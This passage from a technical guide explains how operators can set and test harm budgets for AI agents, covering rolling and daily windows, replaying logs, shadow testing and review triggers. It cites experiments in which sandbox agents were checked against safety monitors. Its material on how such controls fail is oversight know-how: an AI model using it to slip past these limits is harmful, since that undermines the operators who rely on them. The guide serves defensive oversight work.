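Suppose the harm lasts 60 days, twice as long as the operator estimated. Under the rolling window, the agent adds 10 more units from day 31 to day 40 while the first 10 are still outstanding, so the total reaches 20.

Suppose the harm lasts 30 days, as estimated, but the operator enters a charge only when a customer complains, 20 days after the reply. The rolling counter stays at zero for 20 days and reaches 10 on day 30. By then 30 units are outstanding, as many as there would be without a budget. The agent then stops for 40 days, because complaints about replies it has already sent keep adding to the total. For the last 11 of those days, no harm is outstanding. The agent starts again on day 71, and complaints about the new replies take another 20 days to arrive. By day 90 it has caused 50 units in total.

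| Counter | Peak with correct estimates | Peak if harm lasts 60 days | Peak if charges wait 20 days for discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily, cap 2 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Rolling 30 days, cap 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Fading, cap 5.9 | 9.6 | 13.7 | 26.3 |

For the two counters that otherwise meet the limit, late discovery does more damage than underestimating how long harm persists. Under the rolling window, estimating persistence at half its true length at most doubles the outstanding harm, however fast the agent works. But the damage from late discovery grows with the agent's pace. An agent that causes 5 units of harm a day would have 110 outstanding before the same counter stopped it. At one unit a day, the two errors lead to the same peak if discovery takes 10 days.

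An operator that charges expected harm when the agent acts avoids most of this problem, but then the size of the charge matters more. If each reply does twice the harm it is charged for, the rolling window allows 60 units of harm in 90 days and 20 at once. The operator would start to learn of the mistake from complaints only after 20 days. So it makes sense to start charging at the time of the act, and to check those charges against audits, before spending much effort refining the estimate of persistence.

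### Replaying a real log

The log must record the time and charge of each action, and the dates on which any harm began and ended. The operator first rebuilds outstanding harm day by day, adding each harm on the day of the act and subtracting it on the day it ended. The log should start at least one persistence period before the days being tested, so that it includes older harms. The most recent weeks will show too little harm because some of it has not been discovered yet, so the operator should leave those weeks out or add an estimate of the missing harm.

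The operator then goes through the actions in order, applying one candidate window at a time. If an action's charge fits within the remaining budget, the action goes ahead. If it doesn't, the operator marks it as blocked and leaves its charge and harm out of all later totals. This last step is easy to forget. If the operator in the 90-day example kept adding the charges of blocked replies, the rolling total would stay above 10 from day 11 onwards, and the operator would count 8,000 blocked replies instead of 6,000.

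The invented log below contains four mailings. The operator counted each mailing's full harm against the budget in advance, and the harm limit is again 10 units.

| Mailing | Day sent | Charge and harm | Day the harm ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Second | 10 | 5 | 45 |
| Third | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| Fourth | 28 | 4 | Still open |

In reality, 12 units were outstanding from day 28 to day 44. Three candidate budgets, each with a cap of 10, give different results.

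| Candidate | Mailings blocked | Peak outstanding | Days above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling 14 days | None | 12 | 17 |
| Rolling 30 days | Third and fourth | 9 | 0 |
| Rolling 30 days, with release when harm ends | Fourth | 9 | 0 |

The 14-day window is too short to prevent the breach. The 30-day window prevents it but also blocks the third mailing, because the charge for the first mailing is still in the total eight days after its harm ended. Releasing the settled charge gives the same protection and lets the third mailing go out.

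If the record contains thousands of actions, the operator should count the days above the harm limit, the useful work blocked, and the requests for an exception under each candidate window. The operator can check a sample of the blocked actions to estimate how many would have been harmless. The log doesn't show what a reviewer would have decided about each exception, so the operator can run the replay twice, once with every request refused and once with every request approved, to see how much the results depend on the reviewer.

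Testing several caps with each window is also useful, because a lower cap sometimes blocks few routine actions. In the purchasing simulation by Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, halving the budget still let through 93 per cent of routine purchases. They also propose checking charges against settlement receipts, which record how much money a firm got back.

An operator needs a rule for missing data before the replay starts. When banks test their risk models against past results, the Basel Committee makes them count any day without a usable figure as a day the model failed. The operator could likewise treat an incident with no end date as still open, so that a team couldn't improve its results by keeping worse records.

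### What the old log leaves out

A log made under one budget doesn't show what the agent would do under another. Suppose the operator has 90 days of records from the customer-service agent under the 10-unit rolling window and wants to know the effect of raising the cap to 20. The log contains 30 units of harm, with no more than 10 in any 30 days. If the operator replayed the log under the higher cap, nothing would be blocked and the peak would stay at 10. But an agent actually running under that cap would work for 20 days out of every 30 and cause 60 units of harm in 90 days, with a peak of 20.

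Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *AGENT-RISK* that a replay is valid up to the first point where the old and new rules would lead to different decisions. If the new rule ends the run there, the operator can keep the harm recorded before that point and count none after it. If the agent carries on after a refusal, the log has no record of what it would do next. They therefore recommend making the log under the most permissive rule that is still safe and using it to test stricter ones.

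One test used an agent that typed commands in a sandbox, where harm meant breaking one of the sandbox's rules. The researchers had a log of 7,200 runs and two proposed checks that would refuse risky commands but let the agent try again. From the log alone, they could say only that harm would occur in 24 to 35 per cent of runs under the first check and 10 to 45 per cent under the second. They then restored the saved state at each point where a check would have refused a command and let the agent continue, which gave estimates of 27.9 and 15.8 per cent. The rates in live runs were 28.8 and 16.5 per cent. The reruns needed about half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to reach the same decisions.

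Treating every refusal as the end of a run put harm under the first check at just under 24.5 per cent. A rule that accepted up to 25 per cent would therefore have wrongly approved that check, which failed in the live runs.

The log must also record when each harm occurred. In another test, Zhao and colleagues studied a check that ended risky runs. When the log gave the step at which harm happened, they could guarantee that the check would keep harm to 6.4 per cent of runs. Without that detail, they could guarantee only 15.9 per cent, because the harm might have come before the check stopped the run.

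The replay also assumes that the agent doesn't know about the new rule. When the researchers announced the check in the agent's instructions, 181 of 400 runs ended in an abort, more than the replay had predicted. An operator that plans to show the agent its remaining budget should expect a similar problem. These experiments only covered checks within single runs. A budget that lasts for weeks is harder to replay because one early difference changes the total for every later decision.

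Changing the model makes old logs even less useful. In Zhao and colleagues' test, a new model reproduced none of 99 recorded runs. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, switched models partway through programming tasks and compared what followed with the original recording. After an early switch, the new run matched only the first 3 to 8 per cent of the remaining recorded steps before it diverged. Even when the same model continued, the figure was 27 per cent for one model and 74 per cent for the other. This was a small pilot with two fairly weak models, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) also warns that estimating one agent's results directly from another's logs gives severely biased answers, and proposes a trained simulator instead.

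An operator can get more recent evidence by running the new budget in the background. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a similar feature for agents' permissions, which evaluates a new rule on every live request and counts the decisions it would have changed, but doesn't enforce it. AWS suggests collecting days or weeks of representative traffic before turning the rule on. A budget tested this way needs its own running total that leaves out the actions it would have blocked.

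Background testing doesn't show how the agent, its users or its reviewers react to a stop. Customers who can't reach the agent may write again, leaving it with a backlog when it restarts. To measure these reactions, the operator has to enforce the new budget on part of the work and keep the old one on a comparable part. If harm lasts 30 days, the trial should run for at least two or three months so that the operator can see charges expire and harms end.

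### Signs that the window is too short

A low counter is a bad sign if open incidents are increasing. Under the daily cap of 2, the customer-service agent's counter never goes above 1, while outstanding harm climbs to 30. To find the reason, the operator can check the charge for each open incident. If the charge has dropped out of the counter, the window is too short. If it is still counted but is smaller than the harm, the charges are too low. If the incident never had a charge, it was probably discovered late or is a kind of harm that nobody listed.

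Complaints provide a separate check, and Google compares the number of support tickets each day with the error budget used that day. In its example the two generally rise together, but one day had 40 tickets and no loss of budget, and another had 5 tickets and a 10 per cent loss. Google recommends investigating both. For an agent, many complaints with none of the budget used may mean that the budget is missing some harm. Customers may complain weeks later, so the operator should match each complaint to the day the agent acted.

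Activity may also bunch up after each reset. If charges arrived evenly through the day, about 4 per cent would fall in the first hour after a midnight reset. A figure of 20 per cent suggests that work is waiting for the new allowance, although many companies also schedule routine jobs for midnight. The operator can check which is the cause by moving the reset to 3 a.m. for two weeks, since a peak caused by the budget would move with it.

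A cause that recurs in every window is easy to miss. If a faulty template produces two wrong prices a week, each weekly total looks small, but after three months the agent has sent about 26 of them. In an example from Google Cloud, an outage used 70 per cent of a service's 30-day error budget and exceeded its 7-day budget. Engineers treat the service as back within its target if they judge the cause to be rare or adequately fixed, but they treat a recurring cause differently. A harm budget should also give recurring causes closer attention, but it shouldn't treat the agent as back within budget because a cause is rare or fixed. Correcting the template doesn't help the customers who were already sent wrong prices.

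### Signs that the window is too long

If reviewers approve the same kind of exception every week or repeatedly raise the cap, the budget may be counting harm that has already ended. But frequent exceptions can also mean the limit is right and people find it inconvenient. Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going* reports that JPMorgan Chase's London office broke the bank's risk rules 330 times in the first four months of 2012. The bank responded by changing how it measured risk, and it lost about $6 billion. Before increasing an allowance or shortening a window, the operator should check how much harm is still outstanding.

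If outstanding harm is low while the agent is blocked, the window is probably too long. Suppose the customer-service agent's errors last only 10 days, but the operator keeps the rolling 30-day window. Even without a budget, the agent would never have more than 10 units outstanding, so none of the 6,000 blocked replies needed to be blocked. The operator could shorten the window to 10 days, or keep the 30-day window and release each charge when its incident is settled. Releasing charges is safer if a few errors last much longer than the rest.

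Google's guidance on when to change a reliability target also considers whether customers are happy. If a service misses its target but customers are happy and the team has little repetitive work, Google suggests loosening the target. If the service meets its target but customers are unhappy, Google suggests tightening it. The first suggestion needs care with agents, because customers who haven't yet noticed an error will also seem happy.

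### When to review the window

If the operator chose the window to cover the worst case, a single day above the harm limit should trigger a review, because it can happen only if a charge or duration was wrong or somebody let an action past the cap. If the window was set at the 90th percentile, one harm in ten should outlast it. If 7 or more of 30 harms do, the estimate is probably too short, because that would happen less than 3 per cent of the time with a correct estimate. The 30 harms should include every harm from the period under review, whether or not it has ended, and each must have started longer ago than the length of the window.

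Bank supervisors make a similar allowance for chance. They expect actual losses to exceed a model's daily estimate about once in 100 days, though banks must record and explain each case. Over 250 trading days, the Basel Committee treats up to four such days as acceptable, five to nine as a reason for questions and higher capital, and ten or more as almost certain evidence of a faulty model. According to the Bank for International Settlements, even an accurate model would produce exactly five such days in 6.7 per cent of 250-day samples.

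A single large incident can justify a review before the agent breaches its budget. Thurgood's *Example Error Budget Policy* (2018) requires a written analysis when one incident uses more than 20 per cent of a service's four-week budget. For an agent with a cap of 10 units, that threshold would be 2 units. The policy also requires the team to plan a remedy for the next quarter if one type of outage uses more than 20 per cent of the budget over a quarter. The 20 per cent figure is a convention rather than a research finding, so an operator can choose another, but should do so before an incident occurs.

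Changes such as a new model or permission, faster backups, a smaller support team or a different audit schedule call for a review even if nothing has gone wrong. A third request within a quarter to raise the cap could also trigger a review, so that a series of small increases doesn't go unnoticed.

For a new target, Google suggests monthly reviews at first and quarterly or less frequent ones later. Monthly reviews are useful for checking an agent's charges and exceptions, but they can't show whether a 30-day window is long enough, because most harms from the past month haven't yet had 30 days to end. Quarterly reviews are better for that. Google also advises recording the reasons for each target, even if it was a guess. If the 30 days for wrong messages began as a guess, the record should include that, because a later reviewer may otherwise mistake it for a measurement.
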